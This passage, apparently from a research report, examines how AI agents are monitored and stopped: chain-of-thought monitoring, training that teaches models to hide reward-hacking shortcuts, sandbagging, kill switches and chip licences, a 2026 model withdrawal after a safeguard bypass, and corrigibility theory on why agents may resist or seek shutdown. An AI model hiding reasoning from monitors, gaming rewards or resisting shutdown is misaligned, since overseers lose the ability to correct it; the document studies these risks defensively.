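The case for monitoring a model's written reasoning is strongest for complicated plans, because current models need to write to think at length. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on mathematics problems without letting it write out any reasoning. The model solved half of the problems that take a person about 3.3 minutes, and did worse on longer ones. A model with that limit would struggle to plan a long deception without writing some of it down. In the February report, Anthropic judges it fairly likely that a model that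 regularly underperformed on purpose in safety research would discuss this somewhere, often enough for a monitor or a user to notice.

According to the same report, the argument fails when the motive for doing bad work and the way to do it are both obvious from the situation. The model then has nothing to work out, so its reasoning may contain nothing to detect. For example, a model doesn't need a plan to write slightly worse code than it could. Monitors can also miss evidence that is in the reasoning. Anthropic's monitor caught 72 percent of artificial samples of reasoning from a model playing a misaligned character. In some of the samples it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

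Reading an agent's reasoning as well as its actions also does not seem to give a monitor a large advantage in Anthropic's tests. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests that give an agent an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, the later version of the monitor caught 94 percent of attempts by agents that did not write out extended reasoning and 97 percent by agents that did. But these tests involve a definite harmful act, which an action log can reveal. Reasoning is likely to matter more when the act is ambiguous, like the payment moved to Friday.

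The evidence supports using a model's written reasoning to detect misconduct, but not to rule it out. If a model writes that it is moving a payment to avoid review, someone should stop it. The company still has to check the payment when the model writes nothing of the kind, because that is only weak evidence that the payment is fine. Anthropic lists models that do much more of their thinking outside readable text among the developments that would undermine its present assessment.

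### How training can blind a monitor

A developer who finds a model planning to cheat will naturally want to train it not to. The danger is that training may remove the evidence and leave the cheating. Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly, which succeeds 70 percent of the time, or take a shortcut that always passes the tests. A success earns a reward of 1, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The average rewards are:

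- 0.7 for honest work;
- 0.5 for a shortcut that the reasoning mentions;
- 1 for a shortcut that the reasoning does not mention.

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than a shortcut the model openly discusses, as the developer intended. But a shortcut the model doesn't mention earns the most, so once the model happens to produce one, training makes such shortcuts more likely, even if the model has no information about the monitor.

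The result can look like a success to a developer that counts only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning, because that count will fall even if the model takes as many shortcuts as before. A monitor that depends on those mentions will miss more of the shortcuts.

Developers can also train on written reasoning by accident. Anthropic works hard to avoid this because it is concerned that such training teaches a model to hide its actual reasoning, but it found that a fraction of its runs had done so because engineers had set up the training software incorrectly. In April 2026 the company stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software and added technical barriers to prevent a repeat. A developer that relies on written reasoning should therefore be able to show from its training records that no reward depended on that reasoning.

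Keeping the monitor's score out of the reward does not entirely remove the pressure on a model to look good to the monitor. Anthropic says that it did not directly train Claude Opus 4.6 to look good to its monitors, but it did use other language models to score ordinary tasks, and a model that learns to satisfy those scorers may also learn something about satisfying a monitor. Selection can have the same effect as training. If a developer discards every version that its monitor flags and releases the first that passes, the released version may be well behaved, or it may have faults that the monitor can't detect.

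A developer can still act on what a monitor finds by stopping the run, looking for the cause and fixing the task so that it no longer rewards cheating. These steps don't reward the model for hiding what it does. The developer can also use one monitor during development and reserve a second, never used for training or selection, to check whether the first still detects cheating.

### The people who answer

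People respond poorly to rare alarms, even when the rule is clear and their own lives are at stake. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and circle for another attempt if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point. The Flight Safety Foundation found that crews did so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Most of the other landings end without an accident, so pilots probably learn from experience that they can usually land safely from an unstable approach.

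Anthropic's coding agent normally asks the user before it runs a command that is not on an approved list. In the *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic concludes that this review appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. This is probably because users become less careful when the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

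Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own checking, can make this worse. A clerk who knows that software has already screened a payment may approve it more quickly. People who have seen many false alarms sometimes make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real one. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

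Besides saving time, the second check therefore gives reviewers more reason to read carefully. In the example above, a person who reads 50 of the first monitor's alarms a day sees a real one about every two days. After the second check, the same person sees about seven a day. Where real cases are much rarer, a company can plant realistic test cases among the alarms to keep reviewers in practice and measure how many they miss.

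### When nobody answers

The go-around figure is a reason not to make a stop depend on someone deciding to order it. When a flag is serious, the program can pause the agent first, and a person then decides whether to let it continue. This makes inattention less dangerous, although a hurried reviewer may approve the restart without reading the log. For the most serious flags, the company can require a written reason and a second person's agreement before the agent restarts.

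After a less serious flag, the agent can keep running while someone investigates, but only for a fixed time. If nobody answers before the deadline, the program can suspend the agent, just as a shutdown valve closes when it loses its signal. The deadline depends on how quickly harm can build up. If, as before, the office agent can commit $500 a minute and blocking its account takes four minutes, a company willing to lose $5,000 needs an answer within six minutes. If the only person on call is asleep and needs fifteen minutes to reach a computer, the company has to lower the agent's spending limit at night or let the program suspend the agent immediately.

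## Stopping a system that is running

For the company, suspending the office agent could mean cancelling the answer the model is writing, shutting down the program around the model, blocking the agent's bank login, or asking the developer to close the company's account. Each stops only part of the agent's activity. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who says that one big switch can shut off every machine in a factory, but that for AI such a switch is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND tells Hall that cutting off a system at a known location is technically trivial, since someone can unplug a cable, but he thinks doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

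### Where a stop can act

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent, from the model down to the power supply. On the customer's side, finer distinctions also matter in practice, such as whether to stop one session or a whole account. The times below are rough and are measured from when someone has decided to stop the system and knows where it is running.

| Where | Who controls it | How fast | What else it halts | What it leaves running |
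|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | The company running the agent, or the model's developer | A second or less | Nothing | The rest of the task, including any automatic retry |
| The session | The company running the agent | Seconds | Other work in that session | Scheduled jobs, orders already sent, agents started elsewhere |
| The account with the developer | The developer | Seconds to minutes | All the customer's other uses of the model | The agent's program, and any other accounts the customer holds |
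| The agent's credentials | The company, or the service they give access to | Seconds, or an hour or more if old logins stay valid until they expire | Other tasks that share the credentials | The model, and tools that use other credentials |
| The model service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes to hours | Every customer's use of that model | The customers' programs, and copies of the model elsewhere |
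| The network | The company, or its cloud or internet provider | Seconds to minutes | All other traffic on that connection, perhaps including the monitor's | Work on the isolated machine, and jobs already started outside it |
| The chips | The data centre's owner; in some proposals, whoever issues licences for the chips | Minutes for rented chips, days if a licence has to run out | Every other job on those chips | Programs and copies of the model on other chips |
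| The power | The data centre's operator or the electricity company | Seconds, if the backup supply goes off too | Everything else in the building | Everything outside it |

Suppose the office agent starts paying suppliers twice. Blocking its bank login stops payments through the bank and still lets it answer email. Perez points out, however, that when an agent loses one tool, its program may retry, use a different tool or send the task another way. If the agent can also pay by company card, the company has to block the card too. Closing the account with the developer stops the model, but the agent's program keeps running and may already have issued instructions. If the company shuts down the program's server instead, a scheduler may restart the program on another one.

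Whoever orders a stop must also prove that they are authorized to do so. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Attackers can disable an agent that obeys anyone who sounds like its owner. Perez therefore recommends that separate software verify who issued the command and carry out the stop, so that the agent neither judges the command nor controls the mechanism.

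### Slowing and restricting before shutting down

Most faults do not call for a full shutdown. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of response for a developer that controls access to its model:

- restricting particular users, for example by blocking one customer;
- limiting how often people can use the model, for example by capping its outputs per hour;
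- restricting what it can do, for example by filtering its outputs or shortening the text it can take in;
- prohibiting certain uses, such as high-stakes ones;
- shutting it down, which can mean withdrawing it from the market or even destroying it.

In one scenario, a developer raises its hourly limit on requests, and startups use the extra capacity to build agents. Journalists then discover that agents based on the model are helping to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be collecting trade secrets about computer chips. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding more tracking. The exemption depends on a list the developer drew up before the incident, because it would not have time to decide which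 customers to exempt during an emergency.

Milder responses are useful because they need less evidence. Suppose a monitor flags the office agent, an investigation will take an hour, and a faulty agent would lose $30,000 in that time. Slowing the agent to a tenth of its normal speed would prevent $27,000 of the loss and cost $270 in delayed work. By the rule given earlier, under which a stop is worthwhile if the probability of a fault exceeds the cost divided by the loss prevented, the company should slow the agent when that probability exceeds

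270 / 27,000 = 1 percent.

Suspending the agent completely would prevent the remaining $3,000, but suppose it costs another $1,500. That further step is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds

1,500 / 3,000 = 50 percent.

The company can therefore slow the agent on a weak suspicion and suspend it if the investigation finds more evidence. Slowing the agent first works for harm that builds up with each action, but not if the agent is about to email the salary file to a stranger, because that single email does all the damage even when the agent runs at a tenth of its speed. To prevent that, the company has to remove the agent's ability to send attachments.

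Feldgoise and colleagues suggest a procedure for choosing among possible stops. Whoever gives the order has to find the source of the incident, identify the least disruptive measure that would halt it, contact whoever controls that measure, and verify that it worked. The need to contact someone is easy to overlook, and a company that has never asked its bank whom to call at night to cancel a batch of payments will lose critical time. When nobody can find the source, as may happen with an agent that has escaped from a test, a broad and disruptive stop may be the only one available.

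Customers also have to know that a developer may do this. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write such restrictions into their contracts and to agree on fallback options with customers beforehand. Otherwise a developer who fears lawsuits and lost business has a reason to wait. Vermeer similarly told Hall that companies have little reason to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial.

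### An immediate cut or a sequenced stop

Safety standards for machinery distinguish between removing the power at once and first bringing the machine to a controlled halt. The choice depends on which would do more harm, the system's next action or a task left half done. If the office agent is copying bank details to an outside address, the company should cut its network connection immediately. If the agent is halfway through the payroll and has merely started to make odd choices, a sequenced stop is better. The company could

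1. block new tasks, scheduled jobs and automatic restarts;
2. hold the agent at the end of its current payment;
3. list the payments the bank has received but not yet made, and cancel the wrong ones through a login that the agent does not use;
4. revoke the agent's credentials;
5. copy its logs, instructions and memory to storage that it cannot write to;
6. shut down its program;
7. check with the bank and every other connected service that nothing is still happening in its name.

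The order of the shutdown steps matters. A company that shuts down the program before blocking restarts may find it running again a minute later. One that begins by cutting the power may corrupt the logs it needs to check which payments went through. In an emergency, the company may have to revoke the credentials first and accept a longer clean-up.

Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, and lists messages, orders, payments, calendar entries and changed records among the things that remain. One remedy is to delay when an action becomes final. A bank can hold a large transfer for an hour, a file system can keep deleted files for a month, and a mail program can wait ten minutes before it sends a message. Perez would require such delays only where the possible harm justifies them, because delaying a payment or warning can also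 do damage. He also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them.

Before the agent restarts, the company should at least know what went wrong or have removed the function that failed. The repaired version should pass a test that the old version fails. Staff should have resolved every payment and message that the stop left unfinished, so that the agent does not send them again. If the fault came from a note in the agent's memory, restarting it with the same memory brings the fault back. A named person should then approve the restart, preferably someone other than the manager whose work the stop has delayed.

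While the system is off, the people who depend on it need a fallback, such as a clerk who can run the payroll by hand. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum service, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. A fallback also makes operators more likely to stop the system, because they have less reason to hesitate if they know that patients will still be treated.

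### Keep-alive signals and off switches in chips

All these methods require someone to send a command or cut a connection. A system with a keep-alive signal instead runs only while the signal keeps arriving. Nitzberg suggests to Hall that every data-centre chip could stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities each minute. The same principle applies to the shutdown valve that a spring closes when the power fails.

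Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. He chose a keep-alive signal because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block would go through the same steps:

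1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser approves further use by signing that number with a secret key. The signed number is a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into the circuit and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
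5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working until a new licence arrives.

An old licence can't be reused, because the block requires a signature on a new random number each time. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Having so many blocks makes tampering harder. An attacker usually needs only one gap to get into a computer network, but here they would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them.

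The size of the allowance determines both how long a chip can run after the authoriser refuses to renew its licence and how long a legitimate chip can keep working when it loses its connection to the authoriser. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that people have time to restore a broken connection. That delay is acceptable for disabling a stolen shipment of chips, but much too long for stopping an agent that is deleting files. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would stop the agent quickly, but a two-minute network fault would halt every hospital and bank that relied on those chips.

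Petrie mainly aims to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. A block stops every job on the chip, whether harmful or harmless. The design also adds a common cause of failure. If an attacker destroyed all the authoriser's keys, the chips would never work again, and a thief who copied the keys could license any chip indefinitely. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to issue a licence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a hacker, or a misaligned AI system, could use an off switch to shut down other people's AI.

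Such a switch also wouldn't help soon, because hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and new chips take even longer to replace the old ones, which would have no blocks. Petrie has also proposed a version in firmware, the basic software stored on a chip, which could arrive sooner but would be easier to defeat. He leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions national regulators and countries that are party to an agreement. Perez adds that the scheme's value depends on who decides about renewals and what evidence they see. For example, an authoriser that renewed every licence automatically would provide no protection.

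### Why a developer cannot recall published weights

Most of the stops described so far work only if somebody controls the computers that run the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A developer can delete its download page and ask others to do the same, but it has no list of the people who already have a copy. Those people can run the model without an account that the developer could close, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies they have.

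Cloud companies can still refuse to run a particular model. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and that refusal does not affect computers people own themselves. Chip licences could stop the model on those computers, but only if the computers contained the new chips, and everything else running on them would stop too.

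Even a cooperative company cannot easily prove that it has deleted a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo service Everalbum to delete models it had trained on users' faces without proper consent. Perez observes that confirming compliance depended on the company's sworn statement, since weights can be copied quickly and outsiders cannot readily confirm a deletion.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and describes the spread of risks after a release as irreversible. A danger in a closed model, which its developer can shut down, may therefore appear a year later in an open-weight model, which nobody can shut down. Before publishing weights, a developer has to set this loss of control against the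 benefits for research and customisation.

### Perez's four questions

Someone who is able to stop a system also needs permission and a reason to do so. According to Perez, any arrangement for stopping a system must specify what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent controls a kitchen oven, which overheats while a child is home alone. The oven can be turned off, and anyone in the room can see the problem. But only the account holder may give the agent instructions, and the child has no account and does not understand the system. Checking only that the oven has an off command would miss this fault. Perez's remedy is a clearly marked manual control that anyone can use without a password.

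The answers can also differ between people at the same site. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A company could divide authority over the office agent in the same way. Any clerk who noticed a strange payment could pause the agent for ten minutes, and the finance manager would then decide whether to suspend it for longer.

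### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government and Anthropic disagreed over nearly all of this in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours on the morning of June 12 trying to persuade the company to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

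The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. It received its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message at 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the order (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available, including the older Claude Opus 4.8, which was recommended in the error message. One user's log cannot establish when everyone else lost access, and some of the delay may have been due to legal questions rather than engineering. But the log is a rare outside measurement of how long a large AI service takes to stop, and an agent would need far less time to do serious damage.

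The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Controlling access by account would have spared most American users, but it would have required information the company had never collected.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in law. The evidence was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, though it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so the company had little to answer and its customers could not judge who was right.

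Access came back in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the controls on June 30 and that users around the world had Fable 5 again by the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

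The two sides worked out these steps only after the stop. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, and on the fifteenth day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even insiders could say only that the limits might end the following week. If the two sides had set conditions in advance, Anthropic would have known what to repair, and its customers would have known how long they might need a substitute.

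### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Such interventions are uncommon among recorded cases of harm. Perez's figure of roughly 80 percent in which nothing stopped the system comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that had 1,480 entries in May 2026. He used 80 entries to develop his questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently answer them for the other 1,400, using a summary and up to eight reports per incident. The questions were whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. He settled disagreements between the models by rules he had fixed beforehand, except those involving agents or physical harm, which he decided himself.

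Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 involved no stop. In the other 241, the stop came from

- a company or other private institution in 76 cases, as when Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016;
- a government agency in 58;
- a court in 41;
- a platform or cloud provider in 34;
- a technical cutoff inside the system in 32.

The built-in cutoff, which is what most people mean by a kill switch, was therefore the rarest kind. Perez judged none of the 972 incidents impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of them, somebody had a usable stop and did not use it. In the other 632, no usable stop existed because either the technology or the authority was missing. Only 35 of those 632 involved agents, and in 30 of the 35 the technology was missing.

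The 80 percent figure supports the conclusion that when an AI system causes harm serious enough for someone to report, people rarely interrupt it in time. It is not a probability of failure on demand, because the database collects harms and near misses, and a failsafe that works without incident will rarely appear in it. Many of the harms were also over in an instant, such as a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as stopping it.

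The coding has weaknesses too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but two coders who each answered "no stop" at random four times in five would agree about 65 percent of the time. On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed in only 60 percent. Perez also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. He classified deepfakes and similar content as lacking a legal remedy instead of a technical one, which partly explains his finding that authority is usually what is missing. The count of stops is therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the other incidents were not stopped.

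### When every car stops at once

A system can also cause trouble by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a request to a remote employee for confirmation before going. Waymo later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Cars waiting in the road added to the congestion.

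A car that waits when it is unsure is normally in a safe state. The problem arose because every car had the same reason to be unsure at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for an answer. While it waits, it may be blocking an ambulance. If each car sent a request only once a year on average, testing a single car would almost never reveal the problem.

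Perez makes a similar point about railways, where a halted train affects every train behind it and controllers have to coordinate the stop across the network. Waymo eventually coordinated a similar stop. That evening it suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. It later began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

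A better failsafe would include a second step, such as moving to the side of the road, for a car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds. Developers of office and coding agents need a similar step, because one faulty update to a shared monitor could pause thousands of agents in the same minute, each waiting for a person to approve its restart. A company can test how its staff would cope by pausing all its agents at once and measuring how long the last one waits for approval.

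## Training a system not to work against its off switch

A bank can block an agent's login without the agent's cooperation. But an agent that can change its own permissions, start copies of itself or mislead the person in charge may be able to avoid being stopped, so researchers have looked for ways to build systems that have no reason to try. Perez finds that this work has made real progress but has not yet produced a robust solution.

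### Why a system may avoid a stop, or seek one

The research mostly deals with goal-directed agents, which choose the action with the highest expected score. Such an agent "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that the outcome scores higher. It can resist shutdown without fearing death, because being shut down would stop it from achieving its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026).

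Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and nothing if somebody stops it first, which happens with probability 0.3. If it leaves the off switch alone, it gets 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 unit of reward, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the switch. The developer might try to correct this by awarding 12 for an orderly shutdown. Leaving the switch alone then yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 on average, but if the agent can give up 1 unit to get someone to press it, it gets 12 − 1 = 11. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove in *Corrigibility* that, in general, an agent gains by giving up some reward to prevent a shutdown if the reward for shutdown is too low, or to cause one if it is too high. They add that an agent that cannot reach its own switch might do harm on purpose so that people will press it.

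A system can also learn to avoid an ending that nobody penalised. Conitzer cites game-playing agents whose training rewarded them only for reaching unfamiliar situations. They learned not to die because death sent them back to the start of the game, which had become too familiar.

Researchers disagree about how common such incentives would be in advanced systems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that the incentives could be very common in new situations. They assumed that training leaves a learner's goal completely open in situations it has never met, so that every goal consistent with its training is equally likely. Few of these goals would favour being off, because being off is only one state and there may be many states in which the agent can carry on indefinitely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption and argues that leading AI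 systems generalise in a similar way to people. For example, someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino one just because it is new. An agent may also have other goals, such as respect for what people want, that count against resisting shutdown.

Thorstad's objection is convincing for situations that resemble the training data. It is less reassuring if a model has rarely received shutdown requests in training, and Thorstad accepts that developers may need to include many of them. Developers therefore cannot take for granted whether a system will resist shutdown.

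### Learning as if no interruption will come again

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more to its owner. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average. The shutdowns were meant only to keep the robot dry, but they also teach it to stay inside and sort.

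Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as an override of the robot's action instead of an event in its surroundings. When somebody presses the button, the robot follows a fixed interruption policy, such as "stop moving", with probability θ, and otherwise follows its own policy. Over time θ rises towards 1. A learner is safely interruptible if, for any interruption policy and any rule for when to interrupt, some schedule for θ makes the learner's own policy approach the best policy for a world without interruptions. Such a learner may be interrupted many times, but it learns the task as if it would not be interrupted again.

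Whether a learner has this property depends on one term in its update rule. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the learner's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it receives a reward *r*, reaches a new state *s*′ and adjusts the estimate. In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, the adjustment is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

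where α sets how fast the learner adjusts, γ how much it values later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions *a*′ available in the new state. A related method, Sarsa, uses

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *a*′ is the action that the learner actually takes next.

On a single trip by the robot, with γ set to 1, carrying a box outside is worth 1 and stopping there is worth 0. Q-learning values the decision to go outside by the best action available there, so it uses 1 on every trip, wet or dry. Sarsa values it by the next action the robot takes, which on wet trips is the forced stop. It therefore uses 1 on dry trips and 0 on wet ones, and its estimate settles around 0.5. Since sorting is worth 0.6, the Q-learner goes out for the boxes and the Sarsa learner stays in to sort.

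Sarsa needs only a small change. After an interruption, the modified version, Safe-Sarsa, draws *a*′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action that the person forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They also prove a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, so great intelligence alone does not make an agent resist interruption.

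The proofs assume that the reward function is correct. For Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa, they also require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, which is why θ cannot simply be 1 from the start. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that the method works only if this parameter changes slowly enough. That is a serious drawback in a failsafe. Under one schedule that satisfies the theorem, the chance that a press does not interrupt the learner is

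*c* / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of times it has visited the state and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, the button fails one time in ten after 100 visits and one time in a hundred after 10,000. On the first visit it always fails, and an unfamiliar situation is where people are most likely to need it. A smaller *c* makes the button more reliable but slows learning in the states where people use it. For an emergency stop, a developer should make that trade and have the button work every time, even if the agent never learns the best behaviour in those states.

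A simpler idea is to delete the interrupted runs from the training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose the finance manager stops the office agent whenever one of its unusual payments turns out to be a mistake. If the developer deletes those runs, the agent learns only from the unusual payments that went well, and will make more of them.

A learner that expects no further interruptions has no reason to disable its off switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch usable. If the warehouse robot's quickest route involves leaving a pallet in front of the button, its estimates give it no reason to avoid doing so. It also won't prepare for a stop. If an agent is shut down at two every morning, Orseau and Armstrong would like it to leave its work in good order beforehand, and they think this may require a completely different solution.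 *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that when there are several learners, interruptions may change the joint behaviour the group learns.

Q-learning is already in practical use, so developers of small control systems can get this property with an existing method. The prospect is less certain for large language models, which developers commonly train with policy-search methods. These methods adjust the model's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, and Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether all of them can easily be made safe in this sense.

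### Deferring to people because the system is unsure

Safe interruptibility makes a learner ignore interruptions. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent instead treats a person's decision to stop it as useful information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the game's agent as aiming only to give a person what the person wants, without being sure what that is. The agent can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the agent off.

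Suppose the agent believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching off: 0;
- deferring to a person who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6;
- deferring to a person who errs one time in five: 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4.

The agent defers to either person because both block most of the bad actions. Now suppose it is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting earns 10, while deferring to the fallible person earns only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the agent acts without asking. (With a perfect judge the two options tie.)

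In general, if the agent thinks the action is good with probability *p* and the person errs with probability *e*, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is the best option only when

*e* < *p* < 1 − *e*.

If the person errs one time in five, the agent defers to them while it is between 20 and 80 percent confident that its action is good. Below 20 percent, it switches itself off, which is safe enough. Above 80 percent, it overrules the person, which is right if its confidence is justified but dangerous otherwise.

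The argument depends on what the agent is unsure about. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction, but which is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal itself. Even an agent that is unsure about its goal becomes more confident as it learns, and so defers less often.

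Training a language model on people's choices between two answers can also make it overconfident. Benavoli and colleagues note that some answers are not comparable, as when one is kinder and the other more accurate. People forced to choose between them may choose differently on different days. A model that assumes one answer is always best will treat this inconsistency as poor judgment, which gives it less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they cannot compare the two. They also show that if people are fallible, a model must represent its own uncertainty to stay under supervision. A standard neural network that outputs a single prediction does not represent that uncertainty.

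In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey objects that a shutdown button is a last resort for a system that has already gone wrong, so it should work even if the system has learned people's wishes incorrectly. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general form of the off-switch game.) Carey would add a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the system's actions. Even if programmers had made large errors elsewhere, the learned part would have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. This design combines the off-switch game with the kind of simple guard engineers put around a learned component. Carey thought it quite feasible within the framework, but training a large model to have exactly those incentives is harder than describing them mathematically.

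### Compensating the system for being stopped

A third approach is to adjust the agent's score so that a shutdown does not lower it. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a scenario in which a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator or control the person unless it is indifferent to whether the explosion happens.

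Soares and colleagues developed the idea as part of a wider study of what they call corrigibility. A corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves people's ability to shut it down, including in any new systems it builds. For the shutdown button alone, they start with two scoring functions. *U*ₙ scores normal work and *U*ₛ scores an orderly shutdown. The agent receives

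*U* = *U*ₙ if nobody presses the button, and

*U* = *U*ₛ + *f* if somebody does,

where the correction *f* depends on the agent's earlier action and makes the two cases equal on average:

*f* = E(*U*ₙ | no press) − E(*U*ₛ | press).

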